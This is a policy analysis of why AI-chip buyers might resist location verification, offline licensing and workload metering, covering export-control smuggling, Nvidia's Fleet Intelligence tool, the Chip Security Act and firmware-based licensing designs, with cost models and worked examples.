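# Buyer resistance to location verification, offline licensing and workload metering on AI chips

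## The three chip features, their buyers and the meaning of buyer aversion

A governed AI chip is one sold with a feature that lets an outside party verify, limit or record its use. Three such features recur in proposals from researchers and legislators. Location verification checks that a chip is in the country or at the site where its owner may use it. Offline licensing makes a chip slow down or stop unless it holds a current licence. Workload metering records how much a chip computes, or what kind of computation it runs. All three burden the buyer, and most buyers could spend their money on something else, so a government that wants to regulate AI through its hardware needs to know which buyers would accept which features, and at what price.

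The chips covered here are used in data centres. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes them as high-performance graphics processing units (GPUs) for large-scale AI work, with massive parallel processing and high memory bandwidth, unlike the consumer GPUs in gaming computers. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimated that these chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips in 2022. They are also very expensive. Nvidia, the leading supplier, reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026.

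### Why governments want to govern chips after the sale

US export controls on AI chips work mainly at the point of sale. Exporters check a buyer against an official blacklist, and after shipment neither they nor the Department of Commerce can reliably tell who holds the chip. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how easily a smuggler can evade the blacklist with a shell company, which costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up online. Investigators may need years to expose it. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China.

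Nvidia no longer disputes that its chips are being smuggled. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He attributed the leak to "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

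CNAS argues that because officials cannot see who uses chips after they are sold, they apply export controls to every shipment above a performance level, so even harmless customers have to do the paperwork. A feature on the chip might allow narrower controls.

The case for these chip features rests only partly on smuggling. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train, but regulators depend on the developer's own count. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found no independent technical way to check such figures in any of them. A workload meter might help regulators check them, but location verification would not.

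### What each feature does

In location verification, a server in a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet. The chip signs its reply with a private key, and the server times the round trip. The delay sets a maximum distance between chip and server, which can be enough to confirm that the chip is outside China. The signed reply can form part of an attestation, a signed statement that proves the chip's identity and the state of its firmware.

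Offline licensing uses a signed digital key to unlock a fixed amount of computation. Once the chip has used up that amount, it slows or shuts down until its operator loads a new key from the licence issuer, which may be a government, the chipmaker or another body. The chip can check the signature itself, so it does not need a network connection.

Workload metering sends information about the computation to an outside party. This information may be a signed count of operations or clock cycles, or a classification of whether a cluster is training an AI model or doing something else, which software infers from power draw, network traffic and memory use.

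These descriptions follow *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) and CNAS. In practice, the features overlap. A licence that expires after a set amount of work needs a meter inside the chip, though the detailed count can stay there and the issuer need learn little more than that the operator wants a new key. A location check can also be used to disable a chip. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might keep the ability to restrain AI, proposes chips that must securely attest to their location to function. The buyer of such a chip discloses its location and also risks losing the use of it.

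The features also differ in maturity, which limits what anyone can know about buyers' reactions. Nvidia already has a location tool in customers' data centres. O'Gara and colleagues judge that research on licensing for AI chips is still at an early stage. The maturity of metering depends on where it happens. Ansari rates workload classification as deployable today at cloud companies that cooperate, while counters on the chip still require research and development.

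### The buyers and their fallback options

Hyperscale clouds such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest customers. They accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The other $47.5 billion came from a group that Nvidia labels AI clouds, industrial and enterprise. This group includes neoclouds, which specialise in renting out AI chips, and enterprises such as banks, carmakers and hospital groups that run AI on their own machines.

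Frontier AI developers train the most capable general models. There are only a handful of them, and some, such as Google, are also cloud providers. Foreign states buy chips for public computing centres and decide what companies on their territory may buy. Unlike an American bank, they worry about giving the United States power over their chips. Kellerman's opinion essay *This Chip will Self-Destruct* calls American tracking combined with remote disabling "an enormous transfer of power to one actor".

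Diverters buy chips to smuggle them, and a seller may be unable to tell them from other buyers. Nvidia put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, on a no-sale list after attempts to inspect some shipments were obstructed. But according to The Korea Times, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed. The Justice Department is still investigating.

A buyer's fallback option is the best thing it can do instead of buying the governed chip. For most buyers, that means older chips without the feature, another vendor's product or rented compute. Venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) observes in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* that hyperscalers are building custom chips to replace Nvidia's, while neoclouds build none. This gives hyperscalers an unusually good fallback. For buyers already shut out by export controls, Sastry and colleagues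 mention smuggled chips, chips below the control threshold, cloud access, larger quantities of lower-grade chips and, as a distant prospect, a supply chain free of American firms.

Domestic chips are the obvious fallback for Chinese companies, but they have been in short supply. An older estimate from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tighter chip controls, put Huawei's capacity at 200,000 AI chips a year, compared with annual Chinese demand of 1.8 million for Nvidia's H20 alone.

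Renting computing power from a cloud provider suits small buyers, and *The Closing Window* proposes that governments push them towards it by limiting direct sales. Renting may not free these buyers entirely from the chip features, since the provider's own chips may be subject to them and the provider may pass on the cost. Renting may also be getting harder for some foreign customers. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* notes that the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, arguing that companies could otherwise bypass export controls through data centres in third countries.

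### Buyer aversion and the choice rule

Buyer aversion is the smallest price cut or other benefit that would make a buyer accept a chip with a feature instead of the same chip without it. If a neocloud would pay $30,000 for an ordinary chip and at most $29,000 for the same chip with a location check, its aversion to the check is $1,000.

Aversion alone does not settle what the buyer does, because the ordinary version may not be on sale. What counts then is the fallback. A buyer takes the governed chip if

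A > C

where A is the chip's advantage over the fallback option and C is the total cost of its governance features. The two sides break down as follows:

A = (V − P) − F

C = D + L + E + S + M

| Symbol | Meaning, in money over the chip's working life |
|---|---|
| V | What the computing is worth to the buyer, leaving the governance features aside |
| P | The price of the chip and the cost of running it |
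| F | What the fallback option is worth after its own costs |
| D | Disclosure: the harm from an outsider knowing where the chips are and who holds them |
| L | Expected loss of access: the probability p of an interruption times the damage H it would do |
| E | Exposure of work: the harm from an outsider learning what the buyer computes |
| S | Added security risk: new openings for thieves and saboteurs |
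| M | Administration: staff time, software, audits, licence renewals |

Each harm belongs in only one term. If a meter exposes a trade secret, the loss belongs in E when an authorised inspector learns it and in S when a hacker steals it. The probability p covers errors as well as punishment. A licence may lapse by mistake, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that false alarms in location checks could disrupt legitimate users.

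In an invented example, a hospital group is considering one chip for which A is $5,000. It puts disclosure at $100, exposure at $1,500, security at $400 and administration at $500. It also sees a 2% chance of an interruption that would cost it $50,000, so L is $1,000. C totals $3,500, which is less than A, so the hospital buys. Then a cloud company cuts its rental prices, which raises F by $2,000 and lowers A to $3,000. The hospital no longer buys, although its aversion is still $3,500 and the feature hasn't changed. To win it back, the seller would have to cut the price by a little over $500, far less than the aversion.

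C can also shrink, or even turn negative, if a feature benefits the buyer. Encrypted links between chips, which O'Gara and colleagues discuss as a way to verify how a cluster is wired together, would also help protect a developer's model from theft. Governments can change the other side of the inequality. CNAS recommends that the Commerce Department exempt chips with approved security features from new export restrictions. A buyer in a country facing such restrictions might then be able to buy only the governed chip, which lowers F and raises A without changing the buyer's aversion.

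### Three things that are not buyer aversion

Much of the public argument over these features comes from chipmakers, whose lobbying is not a measure of what their customers feel. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require location checks, and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia's people told him in private that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) relays his account, but he has nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment. That dispute concerns what chipmakers can build, not what buyers want. Lobbying may still indirectly reflect buyers' views, since Transformer's *Chip location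 verification is the new export control battleground* traces Nvidia's resistance to a fear that overseas customers will lose trust and take their business elsewhere. But this is Nvidia's own forecast, and the company has a reason to overstate the loss.

A government's ban on purchases by its own firms is just as poor a guide to buyer aversion. Suppose Beijing forbade Chinese companies to buy any chip with a location check. Sales to them would fall to zero even if they would all have accepted the check for a one-dollar discount. A ministry's refusal to buy such chips for its own computing centre is different, because the state is then the buyer and the refusal reflects the drawbacks it would face itself.

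A buyer who complains and buys anyway may well have an aversion. A sincere complaint suggests that C is above zero, and the purchase shows that C is below A. That range is wide if A is very large, as it may be for a company with no good substitute for Nvidia's chips. The loudness of the complaint doesn't show where in the range C falls.

### Adverse selection

Insurance is the textbook case of adverse selection. An insurer that charges everyone the same premium tends to lose its healthiest customers first, and those who stay cost more to cover. With governed chips, the risk that each buyer poses is hidden, and the concern is which buyers will leave.

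Adverse selection here includes the loss of either low-risk or risky buyers from the governed pool. Suppose that 90 of 100 buyers are low-risk, meaning regulators have no reason to stop their use of the chips, and that regulators want to watch the other ten. If 60 of the low-risk buyers switch to older chips because they dislike a meter, the governed pool shrinks to 40 and the share of risky buyers in it rises from 10% to 25%. Regulators also lose sight of those 60 companies, whose ungoverned chips make it easier for anyone else to hide. If the ten risky buyers leave instead, regulators are left watching 90 companies that never needed it.

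The insurance analogy does not settle which buyers would leave first. Sick people gain the most from insurance, whereas a diverter gains nothing from a licence and can expect to lose the use of the chip if the licence works. That pushes diverters out first. But a low-risk enterprise with modest needs may find an older chip nearly as good, and then even a small C is enough to make it leave. Which buyers leave first therefore depends on both the costs and the fallback options of each kind of buyer.

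### What kinds of evidence exist

Observed purchases are the best evidence, but they are scarce. Nvidia's location tool, Fleet Intelligence, began as optional software, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). By 30 November 2026 it covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas neoclouds to use it, as CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports. The coverage suggests that some buyers will accept a location check. It does not show how many minded, because the tool also lets customers monitor their chips' performance, and some may have installed it for that. The number is also not large for this market, where a single frontier developer may train on that many GPUs. Acceptance by the neoclouds under the new requirement will be even weaker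 evidence about aversion, because they may lose their supply if they refuse. Nvidia has not disclosed the penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

Stated opposition is easier to find but is weaker evidence, because objectors give up nothing by objecting and are often trade associations or governments rather than buyers. Some evidence comes from analogies with other products. CNAS contrasts the secure module in Apple's iPhones, which protects the customer, with the National Security Agency's Clipper chip, whose built-in back door gave officials access to private data. Such cases help explain what people object to, but phone owners and neoclouds have little in common as buyers. Illustrative arithmetic, like the hospital's $3,500, can show which quantities matter but is not evidence of their size.

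A brief search found no survey or choice experiment measuring chip buyers' aversion to location checks, licences or meters, though one may exist. Chip buyers have been surveyed on other subjects; in an IBM survey, for example, 83% reported supply problems. A choice experiment would be the natural way to measure aversion. Researchers would offer real buyers pairs of chips that differ in price and features, then use their choices to estimate the discount each feature would need. Chipmakers presumably learn something about this from their own sales talks. Without a published figure, it is hard to say how large a subsidy would have to be under a plan like that of *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which would pay public health systems, farm advisory services and educational platforms to be the first users of governed chips.

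## Location verification and what it reveals

Location verification is the closest of the three features to everyday use, and Nvidia has begun to require it of some customers. Its main drawback for the buyer is D, the harm from disclosure. A government can confirm that a chip is still in Malaysia by timing a signal, sending an inspector or taking the owner's word, and each method requires the buyer to disclose different information.

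### How a timed signal locates a chip

The delay-based method, also called ping-based verification, uses trusted computers at known places, which researchers call landmark servers. One check has four steps:

1. The server picks a random number, notes the time and sends the number to the chip.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key that its maker built into it, and returns the signature.
3. The server tests the signature against the chip's public key. A valid signature shows that this particular chip answered. The random number shows that it answered just now, because nobody could have prepared the signature in advance.
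4. The server notes when the reply arrived and converts the delay into a maximum distance.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. The delay includes the way out and the way back, so a chip that answers after t milliseconds is at most

d = 200 × t / 2 = 100t

kilometres from the server. A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km. Some links are faster than fibre, but none beats light in a vacuum, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would allow 1,500 km.

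The chip is usually closer than the formula suggests, because cables do not run straight, routers add delay, and the chip takes time to compute its signature. If these factors accounted for 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip would be within 600 km. The server can't verify this, so it has to keep the larger circle.

Suppose an exporter has a licence to ship a chip to Malaysia, and the nearest landmark server is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply rules out both Hainan and the mainland, but a 20-millisecond reply does not. Verifying that a chip is in Vietnam is harder because Hanoi lies only about 140 km from the Chinese border. A server in Hanoi would have to receive the chip's reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China. Using several servers helps, since the chip must be within the maximum distance that each server's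 reply time allows.

A short delay proves that the chip is near, but a long delay may mean only that the network is congested. The tutorial *AI compute governance* has readers try this with ordinary cloud services. Its author, testing from the Fraser Valley in British Columbia in September 2024, measured much shorter delays for Amazon's cloud than for Microsoft's, and the distance computed from Microsoft's delay was enough to cross the Pacific. The exercise overstates distances because it doesn't halve the round-trip delay. The sensible response to a slow reply is to try again. If the issuer of an export licence instead treats it as proof of smuggling, an innocent buyer faces a risk that should be counted in L, the expected loss of access.

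Transformer notes that GPS signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concludes in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that timing-based verification is much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and precise enough for enforcing export controls.

Location verification is also cheap. In the same report, IAPS estimates that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Another IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, is much higher, at 100 to 500 new servers costing about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless the scheme can use servers that cloud companies already run, as a demonstration with Nvidia's H100 chips did. But even $12.5 million a year, spread over a million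 chips, is only $12.50 per chip, which buyers of $30,000 chips are unlikely to object to.

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* treats location verification as a useful extra layer of enforcement that is not fully secure. It works only on chips that are running and connected, so it is of little use for chips in transit or in a warehouse. ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* points out that it reveals a diversion only after it has happened.

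### Inspections and sworn declarations

An inspector on site can count the machines and read their serial numbers without relying on the chip itself. But visits are slow and expensive, and smugglers can prepare for them. One in Malaysia installed chips for inspectors to see, then shipped them on. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also considers video inspections, where an auditor directs someone on site with a camera. These take fewer resources than a visit but are easier to fake, possibly with AI-generated footage. IAPS suggests using timed signals first, then a video call or a visit when something looks wrong.

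Sworn declarations are the cheapest option and the weakest, because a shell company that plans to disappear in six months doesn't have the reputation and assets that an established company could lose by lying under oath.

In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, published a cost-benefit analysis by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They judged timed signals and physical inspections the two best methods, found the signals more cost-effective, and concluded that the most effective system would probably combine them with a small number of inspections. Some invented figures show why signals might be more cost-effective. If inspectors visited 400 sites four times a year at $10,000 a visit, the inspections would cost $16 million, more than the highest IAPS figure for servers. The inspectors would also see each site on only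 four days a year, while a server can check every chip daily.

CSET's ranking is based on the cost of enforcement, while buyers care about the burden on themselves. Most buyers would probably also prefer answering a signal to hosting a visit, which takes up staff time and puts a stranger in the building. The exceptions are buyers that keep their machines off outside networks, because they would have to open a connection to answer a signal.

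| Method | What the outsider learns | What else the buyer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Timed signal | Which chip answered, roughly where it is, and when it answered | A network connection and some software upkeep |
| Inspection | The exact address, the number of chips, and whatever else the inspector sees | Escorts, staff time, access to the building |
| Sworn declaration | Whatever the form asks for, typically address and quantity | Paperwork, and legal liability if the statement is false |

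### What the buyer discloses

A timed signal doesn't reveal which model is on the chip, what data the model learns from, what the work is for or who the user is. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* gives the example of an operator that rents a server to an authorised customer and later lets somebody else use it. The server stays in the same room and passes every location check. Chinese companies could rent American chips abroad in this way, which NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) describes as a loophole, and the Commerce Department's remote-access rule is meant to close it. The signal's limits are an advantage for a low-risk buyer, because the check leaves E, the exposure of the buyer's work, at about zero.

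Repeated checks reveal more than a single check. Whoever keeps the log can count the chips a company runs in a region and see when a new cluster came online or part of it went offline. A competitor would pay for that information, so it matters who holds the log. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backs mandatory checks, says that under the bill now before Congress, companies would keep the location data themselves unless they suspected diversion. A buyer might accept that and still worry about a leak, which would belong in S, the added security risk.

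Supporters claim that location verification reveals very little. This is most plausible for public clouds. Microsoft already names its Azure regions and publishes typical signal delays between them, so outsiders learn almost nothing new from a check that places a chip in one of those regions, though the number of chips in each region may still be a trade secret. Some clouds want the feature for themselves. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet uses something similar to track its AI chips across its data centres and protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Such an owner could benefit overall from having the feature.

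Even coarse location verification can help reveal a secret military site. A circle 1,000 km in radius will not give away a base, but several thousand chips that begin responding to location checks in the same week do suggest that somebody has built a large computing centre in the area. Chips at an air-gapped site, which has no link to outside networks, cannot respond. For such sites, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund recommends periodic on-site audits. These keep the network isolated but disclose more, because the auditor needs the address. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less revealing design, in which neighbouring systems keep confirming one another's presence: "you don't know exactly where they are, but you know they're together." A smuggler would have to move all the neighbouring systems together.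 A defence ministry might accept this design, but it would more likely insist on an exemption.

Honest and dishonest chip resellers look alike at first. Even an enterprise that legitimately sells four-year-old chips to a university in the same country may have to explain the move, and some bidders may not want a tracked chip. In an invented example, a used chip would otherwise sell for $10,000 and tracking lowers the price by 5%, so the first owner loses $500, which is forty times the highest server cost per chip calculated above. A reseller who diverts chips to a prohibited destination stands to lose the whole profit, because a chip that responds to a location check from Malaysia cannot be in Shenzhen, and one that stops responding gives inspectors a reason to visit.

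### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia described its own tool, which did not yet have a public name, as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves. Its stated purpose was to keep data centres running well by catching power spikes, overheating and failing parts. Nvidia said the software could read data but not change anything on the chip, and that its GPUs contained no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Customers would see their machines on a dashboard, either worldwide or by "compute zones", groups of machines enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

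Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence tool generally available on 11 May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The tool is free to owners, operators and cloud tenants, and Nvidia has published the source code of the program that runs on customers' machines so that they can check what it collects. Besides location, it gathers usage data, which would matter more to a buyer worried about metering. It supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but attestation works only on the newer two generations. On a Hopper chip, such as the H100, the tool therefore lacks the cryptographic proof of identity that a delay-based check depends on.

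Nvidia's release notice describes no such check. The dashboard locates a chip by the zone in which the customer enrolled it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites earlier reports that the software estimates location from network delays, and adds that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, had assumed that Nvidia could see chips turning up in forbidden regions. A buyer weighing D would want to know whether Nvidia receives the data, because the software discloses a good deal if it does and nothing if only the buyer's own engineers see the dashboard.

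Participation became less voluntary in November 2026. Bloomberg reported that computing providers in Southeast Asia had to enrol if they wanted to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, a status that brings public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. The requirement Nvidia announced on 30 November for neoclouds outside the US went further, because it is meant to let the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security audit the identity and location of their chips. Nvidia also said it would visit customers' sites after delivery, CBS News reports. Nvidia set no date for the requirement and did not explain how the geographic check would work in an audit. Three days later, Huang's prepared testimony described a tool that Nvidia had introduced to monitor temperatures and faults as a way to detect and prevent diversion, according to the summary in Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen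 Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*.

### What 100,000 chips prove

Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs but doesn't give a total for comparison. Its revenue gives a rough estimate. If each GPU, with its share of the networking equipment, brings in $50,000, then the $107.6 billion that Nvidia's data-centre business earned in the quarter to October 2026 corresponds to about 2.2 million GPUs, and four such quarters to 8.6 million. The 100,000 GPUs would be a little over 1% of that four-quarter total, or a little over 2% if each GPU brought in $100,000. Four quarters at the latest rate overstate the past year's sales, but they leave out the older chips still in use. One or two per cent of the installed base seems a fair guess, though it could be off by a factor of about two either way.

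Two other figures suggest that the coverage is small. Nvidia says its own cloud fleet has hundreds of thousands of GPUs. South Korea alone plans to deploy more than 250,000, according to Quiver Quantitative.

These installations are also weak evidence that operators accept a location check, because the monitoring that comes with it is free and helps them find costly faults. In Nvidia's announcement, Chuan Li, chief scientific officer of the neocloud Lambda, praised the tool for its alerts and its view of fleet health but did not mention location. The early users also volunteered, and an operator with something to hide could decline, as Jacobs notes.

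It would be just as wrong to infer that the other 98 or 99% refused. Many operators probably already have their own monitoring software or have not yet tried Nvidia's. The early users also agreed only to a dashboard, whereas Nvidia's new requirement makes the data available for government audits.

The neoclouds' response to the requirement would be better evidence, especially if some of them bought fewer Nvidia chips because of it. In the first days after the announcement, press coverage focused on Nvidia and Congress and quoted no neocloud about whether it objected. TecnoAndroid raised practical questions for European clouds, but these were the outlet's own. The neoclouds may have been silent because they were indifferent, or just because they depend on Nvidia for supply and prefer not to complain in public.

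### The Chip Security Act

Unlike a company's own requirement, which the company can withdraw, a law would bind Nvidia and its competitors alike. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties followed with their version on 15 May (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The bill covers chips in export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090, which include the most powerful AI hardware. Exporters would have 180 days from enactment to equip these chips with a "chip security mechanism" that verifies location, and would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

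The bill does not specify how a chip's location must be verified. Software, firmware, hardware and possibly on-site inspection would qualify, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a Foundation for American Innovation paper that supports the bill. Companies would also have to notify the Commerce Department when an exported chip moves from the place named in the licence application. This may be the most burdensome requirement for lawful resellers, because it applies to innocent moves too. The bill gives nobody the power to switch a chip off and includes a clause against backdoors.

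The bill's aims go beyond enforcement. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, the version Representative Huizenga proposed for the previous year's defence bill, begins by declaring that American technology should be the foundation of AI worldwide and that supplying allies with computing power can build goodwill. If allied customers turn to other suppliers because of a location check, the bill therefore defeats part of its own purpose.

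Support comes partly from groups worried about China, such as the Heritage Foundation, where Dorsey called the bill a practical way to find out where the chips go (Dorsey, 2026, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*). Some supporters would also profit from the bill. In June 2026, six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology signed a letter arguing that it would make American chipmakers more competitive (Perlo, 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*). *The Chip Security Act* (ASF and GeoComply, 2026) urges Congress to pass the bill and counted nine sponsors in the Senate and 33 in the House in February 2026. GeoComply, a location-checking company, advertises location verification for export controls as a service. Its experience is relevant to whether checks can work at scale, but it has a financial interest in Congress requiring them,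 so its opinion on that question should be discounted as much as a chipmaker's opposition.

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet, another trade body, and others sent a letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee objecting to the tracking requirements. They called the requirements "burdensome", asked for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation, and warned that the bill could cost too much without meeting its goals. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements potentially infeasible. Critics of the timetable add that major changes to a chip's design usually take two or three years.

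The cost objection is weak if the IAPS figures are even roughly right. The timetable would be a serious problem if the bill required new chip hardware, but Representative Bill Foster argued in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* that much of the technology is already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts Reuters consulted agreed. One IAPS estimate, in Transformer, is that a rollout could take as little as six months. The charge that the checks are untested is weaker now that Nvidia is imposing a version of them, but it still has some force, because a timed check that holds up against a determined smuggler is harder to build than a dashboard that honest customers fill in. The most important objection for buyers is about trust, which cheaper servers would not address. CSIS asks whether embedded controls can replace enforcement by institutions, and whether foreign customers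 will go on trusting American technology.

Nvidia privately assured Foster that it could do what the bill calls for, which also bears on feasibility. Infobae reports that he did not ask the company's representatives why Nvidia had not adopted tracking voluntarily. Huang told senators on 3 December that the supply chain was so sprawling that it was "difficult", if not "impossible", to tell exactly where chips end up, according to WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing*. Both statements can be true despite the apparent contradiction, because Nvidia may be able to confirm the location of any chip that responds to a signal but not know where to look for one that has never responded.

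Congress had not passed the bill when Huang testified. The Senate was considering it as one of three chip-security measures to add to the annual defence bill, which often carries other legislation because Congress passes it every year. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, said on 30 November that the defence bill should include restrictions to keep advanced technology from China, IANS reports, though he did not name this measure. Foster believes the Megaspeed scandal has won the bill support among his colleagues, and he plans a stricter licensing proposal for next year.

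Support from both parties does not guarantee that the Chip Security Act will pass. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025), Congress was preparing in December 2025 to drop other language restricting chip sales from that year's defence bill, a move Bloomberg called a win for Nvidia's lobbying. If the Act does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Until a law passes, Nvidia can decide which buyers have to accept a location check.

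## Offline licensing and the risk of losing access

Location verification can show a government that a chip is missing, but the chip keeps working for whoever has it. Under offline licensing, a chip runs only while it holds a current licence, so a smuggled chip would stop working because the smuggler would have trouble renewing the licence. An honest buyer depends on the issuer for renewals just as much, so the main drawback for the buyer is L, the expected loss of access.

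### How the licence works

The most detailed public design is by Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. He looked for the simplest version that a chipmaker could deliver as an update to firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. It works in five steps:

1. When the chip powers on, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. This is called secure boot. A one-way counter also blocks older signed firmware, which would lack the licensing code.
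2. The chip looks in its memory for an unused licence, a small file that contains the chip's identity number, the licence's own serial number and an allowance of clock cycles. The issuer has signed the file with a private key.
3. The chip tests the signature against the issuer's public key, which is part of the firmware. It also checks that the licence is for this chip and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the number, so that nobody can use the licence twice.
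4. The chip runs normally while a counter subtracts each clock cycle from the allowance.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no more computing until the owner loads one.

A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock, so the allowance roughly sets how long the chip can run. Petrie's sample licence is for 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week.

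Offline licensing has drawbacks even for an owner who does nothing wrong. Switching the chip off erases the rest of the current licence unless the chip has secure, rewritable memory. Petrie would record used licences in one-way fuses if possible, and guesses that a chip has tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burns one fuse, weekly licences for five years need about 260 fuses. A chip with only 50 spare fuses would need licences that last at least five weeks to cover the same period. He also suggests that chips take several readings of their own use and discard the remaining allowance when the readings disagree. An owner would then lose the allowance because of a faulty sensor as well as for tampering.

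Small failure rates matter more in a large cluster. An operator with 10,000 chips on weekly licences needs 10,000 renewals a week, and if 99.99% of them succeed, one chip a week still stops. In a training run where all the chips work in step, one stopped chip can hold up the rest. O'Gara and colleagues warn of the same problem with false alarms from tamper sensors.

Petrie estimates that a chipmaker could have a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, since Nvidia's H100 already seems to have the necessary security features. Ansari rates on-chip counters more cautiously, partly because there is no working prototype. The two disagree less than they seem to, because Petrie concedes that a firmware version is open to physical attack, and the versions Ansari reviews are mostly meant to resist it. One of those versions, also by Petrie, spreads up to 10,000 tiny off-switches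 across the chip and uses less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread.

### What the issuer learns and what it can refuse

An issuer needs little information to run this scheme. The owner submits the identity numbers of its chips, and Petrie notes that an email would do, so even chips with no link to outside networks can be licensed. The issuer then knows who claims which chips and, from how often licences are renewed, roughly how many hours they run. It learns nothing about the model or the data, so E, the exposure of the work, stays near zero. However, Petrie allows for questions about purpose and location on the application form, and an issuer could make a location check a condition of renewal.

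The issuer knows little about the chips it licenses, but it can refuse licences for one chip, one company, one country or everybody. Petrie suggests that regulators who discovered very dangerous capabilities in a frontier AI system might withhold licences more broadly. A hospital's chips could then stop working because of a model the hospital has never used.

Petrie would keep chipmakers out of licensing decisions, because they have a commercial reason not to refuse licences. They would still hold a good deal of power, because the issuer's public key is part of the firmware and whoever signs the firmware can change who issues the licences. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) sketches an architecture in which a security module would also block any chip with out-of-date firmware, so an owner could not keep its original terms by refusing updates.

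### A lapse compared with a shutdown command

Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch. A supporter of licensing could say that a licence isn't one either, because the chip stops when the issuer doesn't renew the licence, without anyone ordering it to stop.

A chip stops when its licence runs out, whether or not anyone has decided to stop it. Under a bill now in Congress, which covers AI systems and not chips, a shutdown would require a government decision. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after a serious incident, but would first have to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. The company could contest an emergency order, or defy it and pay penalties of up to $20 million a day.

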